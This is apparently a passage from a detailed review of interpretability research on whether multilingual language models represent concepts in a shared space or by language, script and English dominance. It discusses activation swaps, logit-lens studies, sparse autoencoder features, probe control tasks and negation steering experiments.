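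For most language pairs, the transplanted concept produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation did, even early in training. The researchers found little sign that the model starts with separate representations and gradually merges them. They could have missed a brief phase of this kind, because their 26 checkpoints, spread over training on 4 trillion tokens, were about 150 billion tokens apart on average.

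They also tried transplanting only English activations, taken from prompts that asked the model to copy an English word. If the shared concepts were English ones, this version should have worked best. It had an early advantage when the output was English. When the output was Chinese or Russian, however, the average from many other languages, with no English among them, worked as well or better. This is some of the best evidence that the common representation is more than a representation of the English word.

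Transplanting a concept improved on ordinary translation most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian. Their shares of the training data follow the same order, with English making up 50 per cent for most of training, Chinese 3 to 4 per cent and Russian 2 to 3 per cent. The model had seen no Swahili, and it largely failed to translate into or out of it. With Swahili as the input language, accuracy in English after transplanting also fluctuated more than with other input languages. So a shared representation doesn't guarantee that every language is well connected to it.

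In the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers added texts translated directly between many languages. The earlier translations had mostly been to or from English. The model became better at translating, particularly for languages with less data, such as Estonian and Finnish. Körner and colleagues think the new translations brought these languages closer to the shared concepts. But the developers raised the share of high-quality text from 9 to 34.4 per cent at the same time, which could account for some of the improvement.

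Körner and colleagues had native speakers examine the outputs, which made some of the apparent gains look less impressive. The French word "avocat" means both "avocado" and "lawyer". The model at first chose "avocado", which the answer key counted as wrong. With the transplanted concept it chose "attorney" and got a point. It did so because the concept was averaged over languages that have different words for the two meanings, which removed the ambiguity, and not because its French had improved. In another case the model stopped copying the French "tour" and correctly wrote "tower". Other errors were somewhat encouraging, since the model was more often partly right than completely wrong, writing "dress" instead of "skirt", for example. For the rarest words, the transplanted version did worse than ordinary translation from French and Spanish.

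The experiment shows that a whole activation can carry a noun's meaning between languages, but it doesn't isolate the direction that represents the meaning. It also covered only the translation of single nouns. Runs on two larger models, Apertus 8B and OLMo-2 7B, suggest that the findings may extend beyond EuroLLM.

### Taking English away

The models in most of these studies learned mainly from English, so the shared representation might exist only because one language dominated. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They made versions in which English was 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the text and divided the rest equally among the other four languages. Their main models had 12 layers and about 177 million parameters (learned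 numbers), less than a fortieth as many as Llama-3-8B.

They gave each feature a score based on how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

$$H(f)=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l\log p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of the passages activating feature $f$ that are in language $l$. A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, one equally active in French and German but in no other language scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1.

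In every mixture, from 20 to 90 per cent English, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The researchers then trained a model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its scores followed the same curve, peaking in the fifth and sixth layers. A model therefore needs neither English nor a dominant language to develop features common to several languages.

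Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a property of the architecture, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. They trained smaller, four-layer models on children's stories translated into the same five languages, and the score was about the same in every layer. These models had the same general design as the larger ones, so the design can't be sufficient to produce the pattern. Depth may be necessary, though the smaller models were also trained on different text. Like the overlap score, this score doesn't show what the features respond to.

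The researchers traced circuits for particular prompts to see what some of the features were doing. When the next word had a meaning of its own, as in a sentence listing the four seasons, the middle of the circuit was the same across languages. When the next word was a preposition, such as the "of" that follows "It was a piece", the circuit was mostly specific to one language. This need not conflict with Brinkmann and colleagues' finding about grammar, because many languages mark plurals, whereas the choice of "of" after "piece" is specific to English.

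Harrasse and colleagues also offer an explanation for why a model can have a shared concept and still do badly in one language. The version with 90 per cent English failed to give the opposite of "men" in Arabic. A group of features relating men to women was active in most of the other languages but missing from the Arabic circuit. When the researchers activated that group by hand and weakened the features that copy "men", the model gave the right answer in Arabic. So the model could use the concept in Arabic, but the Arabic prompt had not activated it.

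Part of the trouble was how the model splits words. The researchers had built its vocabulary from equal amounts of text in each language, yet it still cut Arabic words into meaningless fragments. For example, it split the word for "radar" into three pieces that didn't match its prefix and root. The first few layers then had to reassemble the word before the model could use its meaning. Across languages, the more a model had to split words, the weaker the connection from those words to the features that lead to the answer (correlation −0.82). A probe could miss a harmful request in Arabic for the same reason, even if the model had a working shared feature for harm.

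### Why models would share concepts

Apart from these experiments, limited capacity is a reason to expect models to share concepts across languages. A model that represents 10,000 concepts separately in each of 23 languages needs 230,000 directions, but it needs only 10,023 if it has one direction for each concept and one to mark each language. The real saving is smaller, because the model also needs features for recognising and producing the words of each language. Brinkmann and colleagues make this argument from capacity for grammatical number.

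Sharing also makes learning faster. Finnish accounts for only about 1 per cent of EuroLLM's training text. A model trained on Finnish alone would have to learn from this small amount of text what a plural is and how it affects the rest of a sentence. If the model already has a plural feature from English and French, it can learn that the *-t* in "koirat" ("dogs") marks the plural and then reuse much of what it learned from those languages.

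Brinkmann and colleagues report that Anton Schäfer and others trained small models on English and a copy of it in different tokens, a setup close to the earlier thought experiment. When data was scarce, the models learned both versions better from an uneven mixture than from an even one. Brinkmann and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with real languages. A model trained mostly on one language may form more general concepts that it can then extend to others, while one trained equally on several might begin with separate concepts and never merge them. However, models trained by Harrasse and colleagues developed shared features from balanced mixtures too, which counts against the stronger claim that shared concepts require an uneven mixture.

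In 2020, Chi and colleagues noticed a weakness in the argument from economy. A model could reasonably keep its languages apart so that learning one didn't interfere with another. Interference is a real problem because languages divide up grammar differently. Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, and two languages with grammatical gender may put the same noun in different genders. Brinkmann and colleagues say nobody knows the best balance between sharing features, which saves parameters, and keeping them separate, which could represent each language more faithfully.

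Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than the smaller model that Lindsey and colleagues compared it with, and the four-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues had no distinct multilingual middle. This suggests that saving space is not the whole explanation for sharing, because small models have the least room and would then share the most. One possible explanation is that sharing itself takes up layers. To use one feature for "large", a model has to map "grand", "large" and "大" to it, and later convert it back into the right word. A small model may not have enough layers to do this and also work with the concept. On this account, sharing would save space in a model of any size, but only larger models can take full advantage of it.

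However, the evidence on how model size affects sharing is limited. Lindsey and colleagues compared only two models, which may have differed in more than size. A very large model could also have room for separate representations wherever they improved its predictions, so the amount of sharing might level off or fall as models grow. All the models described here are much smaller or older than the ones companies were running in late 2026. A company that wants to rely on a shared feature in a current model would need to repeat the overlap measurements and the swaps on that model, in the languages its customers use.

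## The case that representations are divided by English, script and language

One objection to the idea that models hold concepts common to all their languages is that the shared space is really an English one, and a model in effect translates other languages into English and back. The other is that much of what a model computes is specific to one script or language, and researchers looking for shared features tend to overlook it.

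### English in the middle layers

A model chooses its next word by multiplying the activation at its last layer by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. If $h$ is the activation and $U$ the matrix, the probability of token $t$ is

$$p(t)=\frac{e^{(Uh)_t}}{\sum_s e^{(Uh)_s}}$$

Activations have the same length at every layer, so researchers can also apply $U$ to an activation from the middle of the model. This technique, the logit lens, gives the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

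In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was about 90 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then asked for the Chinese for "fleur" ("flower"). The last layer gave the right answer, "花". Some of the middle layers gave "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

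The researchers repeated this with 139 Chinese words and with smaller sets in German, French and Russian. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens showed no clear word in the first 40. English versions of the answer were the most likely from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese versions were the most likely in the last ten. A similar pattern appeared when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, a task that involves no translation. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English.

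The lens can read only the part of an activation that points towards words, so Wendler and colleagues stop short of concluding that Llama-2 translates everything into English. They measured how closely the activations lined up with the rows of $U$, compared with how closely those rows line up with one another. The result was about 20 per cent until layer 70, rising to 30 per cent at the end, so the middle layers contain a lot of information that the lens cannot read. The researchers propose that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. Suppose an activation for the concept of a flower scores 5 against the row for "flower" and 3 against the row for "花". The lens will then make "flower" about seven times as likely as "花" ($e^2\approx7.4$), even if the activation is some distance from both words.

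Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, give English a larger role. They had four models write freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote about a boat on a lake, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as "water", "lake" and "sun", but "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. In Mandarin, 71 per cent of Gemma-2-27B's words passed through English, compared with 41 per cent for Aya-23-35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages. Training on more languages may therefore weaken the effect, although the models differed in other ways.

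Schut and colleagues also tried to make the models write about particular topics. For each of 72 words, such as "animal", they computed a steering vector, the difference between the model's activations on sentences containing the word and on other sentences. They added this vector to the activations while the model wrote. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and output were in German. Schut and colleagues argue that in a truly universal space, vectors from every language would work equally well.

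This doesn't follow if some vectors are simply more accurate than others. Suppose the model has one direction $u$ for animals in every language, and sentences in language $L$ yield the estimate

$$v_L=u+e_L$$

where $e_L$ is an error caused by whatever else those sentences have in common. A model that has seen far more English probably encodes English sentences more cleanly, which would make $e_L$ smallest for English. English vectors would then work best although the concept was the same in every language. The success of Körner and colleagues' averages without English supports this explanation, because averaging over many languages should cancel the errors. Their experiment on single nouns doesn't settle the matter for free writing, however.

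Another of Schut and colleagues' results fits a shared space rather well. They mixed the activations for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch. If each is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, a mixture is

$$\alpha h_{\text{nl}}+(1-\alpha)h_{\text{en}}=h_{\text{Ottawa}}+\alpha h_{\text{Dutch}}+(1-\alpha)h_{\text{English}}$$

and the Ottawa part should survive whatever the value of $\alpha$. The models did go on answering such questions about as accurately as before, and only the language of the answer changed. They answered in English more often than in the other language. So English may be the favoured output even where the fact itself is common to both languages, which is also how Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku.

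Generalising from any one of these models is risky. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares several ways of estimating which language dominates at each layer. For a given model and method, the results change little with the subject matter or the list of candidate languages, but they can differ substantially between models. Harrasse and colleagues showed with their models that sharing doesn't require English, but English may still shape the shared space of a model trained mostly on English.

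### English in the plans of agents

Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, looked for reliance on English in behaviour instead of activations. They tested eight models as agents, which work through a task by calling tools. The models received the same tasks in a total of 41 languages and could call Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize and Finish. The tools weren't connected to anything, so the experiment recorded which tools each model called and in what order.

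Models don't always produce the same steps when they repeat a task in the same language. The researchers therefore ran each task twice and divided the agreement between languages by the agreement between two runs in the same language. With random sampling turned off, the four main models scored between 71 and 73 per cent. But plans for unrelated tasks agree more than half the time, and correcting for that reduces the scores to roughly a fifth of their size.

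The plans relied heavily on English. Translate was the most common tool in all five public benchmarks, and about 99 per cent of the characters in the models' written reasoning were plain Latin letters and punctuation, even when the task was in Hindi or Tamil. Telling the models to reason in the language of the task had almost no effect. On tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma-3-27B wrote its reasoning in such a script 0.79 per cent of the time, and Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages, 0.08 per cent.

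Mukherjee and colleagues then removed the Translate tool from four of the models. This shortened the plans, from 4.1 steps to 3.1 on average for Llama-4-Maverick. Short plans agree more easily, so plans in different languages misleadingly appeared to become more alike. Among plans of similar length, removing the tool reduced agreement on four of the six benchmarks for Gemma, Llama-4 and Qwen3-235B, but on only one for Sarvam-M, which had used the tool least.

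In the opposite experiment, the models had to begin every non-English task with Translate:

| Model | Non-English runs that did not already begin with Translate | Benchmarks on which the requirement increased agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 57% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 19% | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 2 of 6 |

The researchers predicted that the requirement would help most where models used the tool least, and they recorded their predictions for Sarvam-M and Llama-4 before testing those models. But the same ordering could also arise because most of the language pairs they compared don't include English. If every non-English plan has to start with the same step, those plans become more alike, particularly in models that had often left the step out.

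The study is good evidence that these agents plan in English and are hard to prompt into planning in another language. It is much weaker evidence about how they represent concepts. An agent could represent a refund the same way in Hindi and English and still write its plan in English because most of the plans it learned from were in English.

### Neurons and features that follow the script

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, argue that models divide languages largely by how they are written. In four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they examined individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features, which they call units.

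Verma and colleagues began by finding units associated with particular languages. For each unit, they measured how often it was active on text in each language and computed the entropy of these rates. With 11 languages the maximum entropy is 2.40, and a unit active on 30 per cent of Hindi tokens and 1 per cent of tokens in each of the other ten languages scores 1.14. From the neurons that were active often enough in at least one language, Verma and colleagues selected the 1 per cent with the lowest scores. Harrasse and colleagues used the same score to measure sharing, but they divided it by its maximum and averaged it over features.

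Next they rewrote the same sentences in Latin letters. The Hindi word for "water", "पानी", becomes "pānī", or "pani" without the accents. They selected units again using the rewritten text and compared the two lists. The overlap score was mostly below 0.3. If the units for Hindi represented the language itself, most of them should have appeared on both lists. Overlap with the units for English was close to zero, so the model wasn't simply processing romanised Hindi as English. Even removing the accents changed many of the units selected.

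Different tokens would explain why the lists differed in the first layers, but the lists also differed in deeper layers. For neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9.

A model might also use different units for romanised text because it doesn't understand that text. Verma and colleagues tested this by having the models translate text in the original script and in romanised form into English. On their measure of translation quality, Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 for Russian in Cyrillic and 0.67 for romanised Russian, so it understood both. It did much worse on romanised Japanese, where the score fell from 0.67 to 0.14, and romanised Urdu, where it fell from 0.68 to 0.19. Hindi was in between, falling from 0.72 to 0.42. Poor understanding could therefore explain much of the separation in several languages, though not in Russian. The overlap also rose from about 0.11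 in Llama-3.2-1B to about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, which suggests that the division may shrink as models improve.

By contrast, *The Latin Substrate* (2026) proposes that different scripts for one language pass through partly shared representations. This could be true even if the units that identify each script are separate. The paper cites earlier findings that romanising low-resource languages can improve a model's performance, and that romanised forms of words appear in intermediate layers.

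Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the selected units much less than romanisation did. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap was often above 0.7. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the units respond to words and letters more than to grammar. However, they had chosen units that distinguish languages, and a Thai sentence is still recognisable as Thai after its words are shuffled.

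The researchers also tested whether the units carried information about linguistic structure by trying to predict each language's family, syntax and sound system, as recorded in a database, from each unit's average activation in that language. Units selected for both native and romanised text gave the best predictions. Language family was easy to predict from the early layers, but the sound system only from the deepest ones. With few languages and many units to try, some predictions will succeed by chance, so the scores are less informative than the comparison between groups of units. That comparison suggests that the few units unaffected by script carry more information about the language itself.

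Finally, Verma and colleagues altered the units and measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the units that had survived shuffling multiplied the perplexity of Hindi text by 2.8, compared with 1.06 for randomly chosen neurons. The model also began to mix Latin and Devanagari letters within words. Switching off the units selected only for unshuffled Hindi multiplied perplexity by 1.08.

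Researchers replaced the romanisation units' activations on Hindi text with their averages on English text, and vice versa. In Llama-3-8B, this multiplied Hindi perplexity by 7.7 when applied to units specific to Hindi in its own script, but by only 1.06 when applied to units common to both native-script and romanised Hindi.

The paper's main text concludes that units unaffected by changes in surface form matter most for generating text. An appendix concludes nearly the opposite, that the most important units are those tied to script. The appendix fits the Llama results better. Shuffling leaves the script unchanged, so units that survive it can still be tied to script. The units that survived romanisation had little effect. The Gemma-2-2B results fit the appendix less well, since replacing that model's script-independent units more than doubled Hindi perplexity. The researchers did not test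 in either model whether changing a unit altered a particular concept, such as the plural.

### What the selection leaves out

The main weakness in the argument for division is that the researchers selected the units with the lowest entropy. That selection discards a plural feature that is equally active in Hindi, Russian and English, because such a feature has about the highest possible entropy. Finding that the remaining units are specific to a language or script therefore can't show that the discarded ones are.

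Imagine that a Hindi text activates 950 units. Of these, 900 represent its content and 50 identify Hindi in Devanagari. The romanised version activates the same 900, plus 50 others that identify romanised Hindi. The overlap score for all active units is

$$\frac{900}{900+50+50}=0.9$$

but for the selected units it is 0. Verma and colleagues allow for something like this, since they write that language-neutral components coexist with script-specific neurons. Their evidence still supports a narrower claim. If the models had many units for Hindi that worked in either script, the method should have found them in both versions. It found few, so the models seem to have little that represents Hindi independently of how people write it.

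The search for autoencoder features is narrower still. A feature qualified only if it was active in at least 98 per cent of the examples in some language and on at least 10 per cent of that language's tokens. A feature for dogs or harmful requests would fail in every language because most sentences involve neither. So the romanisation test on features provides almost no evidence about whether ordinary concepts are shared.

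Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) developed this version of the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, using the same filter. They searched about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B using text in 15 languages. They counted a feature as specific to one language if it passed the frequency test and was less than half as active in every other language. They found 540 such features, about 0.03 per cent of the total, mostly in the middle and late layers. The filter keeps only very common features, so the true number of language-specific features could be much larger.

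These features affect what the model writes. Suppressing the features for one language increased the model's perplexity in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Strengthening them could make the model write in that language. The features also identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task.

Andrylie and colleagues used the same method to find features shared across languages. Features shared by nine to 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. Those shared by two to eight were mostly in the middle and late layers, as were the language-specific features. One model can therefore contain both shared and language-specific features, as the three-stage picture in the previous section predicts.

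### When a model settles on a language

Even if all its concepts are shared across languages, a model needs some language-specific information to choose which language to write in. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested when the model makes this choice. They looked for passages that a model translated well in one direction (say, Hindi into English) but badly in another (say, Kashmiri into Chinese). They then copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time, and looked at what the model wrote.

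In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying an activation from a translation into English had little effect before layer 15. At layers 15 and 16 it began to switch the output to English, and it eventually did so in 68 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the languages. An activation from a different passage worked just as well, so the last token at this point carries a signal to write in English that doesn't depend on what the passage says.

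Only from layer 17 on did an activation from the same passage improve the translation more than one from another passage. The difference was clearer in a multiple-choice reading test. When the activation was copied from the same question in a language the model handled better, accuracy was 22 per cent at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. When it was copied from a different question, accuracy stayed near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. However, the answers were single letters, so the activation may have carried only the letter, not the passage's meaning.

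The choice of a particular language other than English seemed to come later, around layer 24. The evidence for this stage is weaker, because copying activations between translations into Ukrainian and Russian changed the language only about 8 per cent of the time. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models. English appeared first, then content, then the final language (layers 18, 19 and 28 in Qwen3.5-9B, and layers 13, 14 and 24 in Llama-3.1-8B). The change was more gradual in Llama. They tested only the last token, so the models may have represented the content earlier at other tokens.

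In these results English is the default output language, but that default is separate from the content, which is a difficulty for the view that the content itself is English. The results also show a limit of autoencoders. Copying a whole activation put 76 to 97 per cent of Gemma's outputs into English, while changing three to seven hand-checked features per layer left the figure at its usual 0 to 5 per cent. A study of features alone could therefore miss an important signal about language.

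### Telling the views apart

To test for division by script, researchers would have to choose features by concept rather than by language. They could find a feature for negation using Russian sentences in Cyrillic, then check whether it is active on the same sentences in romanised form and whether removing it has the same effect on the model's answers. The test should include only sentences that the model interprets correctly in both scripts. If the feature does not carry over to the romanised sentences even though the model still interprets the negation correctly, the concept is divided by script. If it does carry over while the units that identify the script change, the division is in how the model processes Russian input and output.

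Testing the English-centred view requires a different comparison. Researchers could make steering vectors from English and from several other languages, using enough sentences in each to make the vectors equally reliable. They could measure reliability by checking how closely two vectors made from separate halves of the sentences agree. They would then test all the vectors on a language that supplied none of the sentences, such as Turkish. If English vectors still worked best, that would be good evidence that the shared space is centred on English. If the advantage disappeared, the more likely explanation for the earlier results would be that English gives cleaner estimates of a concept common to all the languages tested.

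## Whether a shared feature is one the model uses

Part of the disagreement about shared concepts is over what kind of measurement counts as evidence. The table lists the kinds from weakest to strongest.

| What researchers observe | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Translations activate many of the same features, beyond chance | The model processes the languages entirely separately | What the features respond to, and whether they have any effect |
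| One probe, trained on all the languages, reads the concept in each | The activations carry no simple signal for the concept | Each language may have its own direction, or the probe may have memorised words |
| A probe reads the concept in a language absent from its training | The probe only combined separate directions or word lists | The model may not use what the probe reads |
| Changing one feature changes behaviour in every language tested | The feature is a by-product with no effect | The change may disturb much else besides the concept |
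| Changing it alters the intended concept and nothing else | The effect comes from general disruption | Other tasks, and languages nobody tested |

### Overlap and chance

Suppose a dictionary has $N$ features, and two unrelated texts activate $a$ and $b$ of them at random. On average they will have $ab/N$ features in common, which gives an overlap score of about

$$\frac{ab/N}{a+b-ab/N}$$

If $N$ is 10,000 and each text activates 2,000 features, the texts share 400 by chance out of the 3,600 active in either, and the score is 0.11. If each activates 5,000, they share 2,500 of 7,500 and the score is 0.33. When a feature counts as active if it appears anywhere in a text, as it did for Lindsey and colleagues, longer texts activate more features, so their scores can triple without any shared meaning.

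The formula also assumes that all features are equally common, which makes its answer too low. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared sentences at their last token, using dictionaries of 16,384 features in which only 10 to 20 are typically active at once. For two sets of 15, the formula gives 0.0005, but unrelated English and Russian sentences scored 0.13 on average, presumably because some features are active on almost any text. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases scored 0.39, so about a third of that score is unrelated to meaning.

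Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, found that the overlap between translations rose as the samples got longer. They thought that meaningless activations might accumulate in long texts, or that the model might understand a passage better after reading more of it. To separate these explanations, they compared only the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then only the last. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so accumulation alone should give equal scores, but the last sentences overlapped more. With unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more than the last.

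Jermyn and Gurnee concluded that the model forms a richer representation as it reads, which brings translations closer together and moves unrelated texts further apart. They presented this as preliminary. It is good evidence that context matters, but it doesn't measure how much chance adds to the score of a whole paragraph, and both context and chance could affect the score. Comparing translations with unrelated texts of the same length would control for chance.

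Measures that compare whole activations, such as the cosine, need a baseline too. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) points out that a model's activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. A better measure is how often a sentence is closer to its own translation than to any other sentence.

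Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how sentences are arranged relative to each other in two sets of activations. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained language models to arrange sentences the way people's brain responses do. This raised CKA from 0.10 to 0.34, but training on targets with no real connection to the sentences raised it to as much as 0.31. Zhou and colleagues found a CKA of 0.81 between their separate English and French models, and 0.64 between the Chinese and Arabic ones. Those scores were above a shuffled baseline, even though the models share no parameters. High CKA therefore can't show that a model uses the same features for two languages.

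Evidence is mixed on whether similar activations predict that a skill learned in one language will carry over to another. For African languages, *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.4 for the best similarity measures and 0.1 for CKA. In one task, the correlation was positive within each model but negative when the researchers pooled the models. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Veitsman, Liu and Schütze, 2026) reports that such measures don't reliably indicate whether bringing languages closer together will help or hurt. By contrast, *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports that similarity inside the model predicts how well it learns from examples in another language much better than linguistic similarity does. These measures may help a company decide which languages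 to test first, but they can't replace testing whether the skill carries over.

### What a probe learns by itself

A harmfulness probe with enough capacity could succeed in ten languages by learning a list of dangerous words in each. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this kind of memorisation. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so a probe could predict them correctly only by memorising each word's tag.

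A simple linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A more complex probe, with an extra layer, scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the complex one. The complex probe is so good at memorising that its accuracy on the real task is little evidence about ELMo.

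*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the task rewards pure memorisation. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

Leaving a language out of the probe's training data is a more direct safeguard for cross-language claims. A probe that has only learned a list of dangerous English and French words will recognize little in Yoruba apart from names and borrowed words. If the probe still works in Yoruba, it has probably found something the languages have in common. The model may not use what the probe found, though, and Brinkmann and colleagues' removal experiment can't rule that out either.

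### Changing a feature in several languages

Features that are active in the same situations in several languages often fail when researchers test their effects. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that start translation in Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models. In each model, they found 22 features that were active in all four settings they used, each with a different combination of English, Chinese and Japanese. They then doubled each feature or set it to zero. Doubling a feature that starts translation should improve the result, and setting it to zero should make the result worse.

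Only one feature in each model did this consistently. In Gemma 2, doubling it improved translation in all 23 settings the researchers tried, which also included Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. Most of the other features had small or inconsistent effects, but a few mattered in a different way. Removing one of the Gemma 3 features lowered the quality score by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also lowered the score. The model evidently depends on that feature, but not to turn translation on. Because the researchers changed one feature at a time, they could have missed features that can substitute for each other.

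An effect in every language isn't enough to identify a concept either. Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features common to all 15 of their languages, and the model became worse at predicting text by a similar amount in each. The model clearly uses these features in all of the languages, but this result doesn't show what it uses them for. They could represent a concept or something as general as a word's position in a sentence.

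A study of negation comes much closer to the strongest measurement in the table. English puts "not" after "is", French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, and Vietnamese puts "không" before it. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, took 150 pairs of sentences in each of four languages, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They computed a direction for negation in each language by averaging the difference between the two activations:

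$$d=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\left(h_i^{\text{neg}}-h_i^{\text{pos}}\right)$$

They then added $d$ to the model's activations while it read a positive sentence, or subtracted $d$ while it read a negative one, and checked the translation. They counted the translation as a success only if it gained or lost the negation, stayed in the right language, avoided degenerate repetition and otherwise kept its content.

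Across six models, the direction computed from English sentences added a negation in 48 to 100 per cent of cases and removed one in 77 to 99 per cent, depending on the model and language. Random directions typically worked in none. In three of the models, the English direction was also tested on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which hadn't been used to find it, and it worked in at least 85 per cent of cases. In translations from Chinese, subtracting the direction computed from Chinese sentences could change "unwilling" to "want", so the effect isn't limited to the word "not".

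The directions for different languages were similar but not identical, with cosines from 0.48 to 0.82 (angles of about 61 to 35 degrees). Some of the difference may come from estimating each direction from only 150 pairs, and some may be real. The results for single autoencoder features were similar. One feature in Gemma-3-4B worked at least 91 per cent of the time in all four languages, while the chosen feature in Llama-3.1-8B removed only 57 per cent of Vietnamese negations.

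Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues note that Brinkmann and colleagues had found little sharing of features for negation. The two groups used different models and dictionaries, but their contrasting results suggest that comparing lists of features can underestimate sharing as well as overestimate it. The newer study covers only translation, and a model may rely on something else when it answers a question about a negated sentence.

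Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, paid more attention to side effects. They studied three grammatical patterns across 15 languages, though not every pattern in every language. In one of them, the model reads "The man near the cabinet" and has to continue with "is", or reads "The men near the cabinet" and has to continue with "are". Let $b$ and $s$ be the activations for the two versions. The researchers trained a unit vector $r$ so that replacing $b$ with

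$$b+\big((s-b)\cdot r\big)\,r$$

would make the model continue the first sentence with "are". Everything at right angles to $r$ stays as it was.

A vector trained to change a model's answer might push the model towards all sorts of words, so the researchers checked whether $r$ also shifted the model between unrelated continuations such as "dog" and "run", or affected the other grammatical patterns. Vectors trained in one language had consistently larger effects on the same pattern in other languages than on these controls. The effects were stronger between languages with similar grammar, so the degree of sharing appears to vary. Different ways of intervening can still give conflicting results for the same concept, which becomes a practical problem for safety probes.

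### What autoencoders miss and labels hide

A result about features also depends on the autoencoder that found them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values. The random versions scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). In an artificial test where the researchers knew the true features, three of four leading autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of them. An interpretable feature is therefore weak evidence that the model itself makes the same distinction. Intervening on the feature can still show that its direction affects the output.

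An inactive feature is also poor evidence that a concept is missing. In controlled tests, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined features whose learned directions were close to the true ones. Even in a well-trained autoencoder, 9 per cent of these features never became active when the concept was present, and in a degraded one the figure reached 77 per cent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes two more reasons a feature may be inactive when its concept is present. An autoencoder may split one concept among several features, or a specialised feature may replace a general one in some contexts. For example, a general feature for violence might be inactive on a Yoruba text about a stabbing because a feature for knives is active instead.

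Training an autoencoder mostly on English makes such gaps more likely in other languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared two sets of autoencoders trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text, one in English only and the other spread evenly over 21 languages. The multilingual set gave better control over which language the model wrote in, clearly for Gemma-2-9B and by a smaller margin for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers believe that English-only training weakens both the features that languages share and the rarer ones specific to a language. If so, it could lead a study to overestimate or underestimate how much languages share. The experiments only tested control over the output language, so we can't tell from them how much the problem affects concepts like "plural" or "harmful request".

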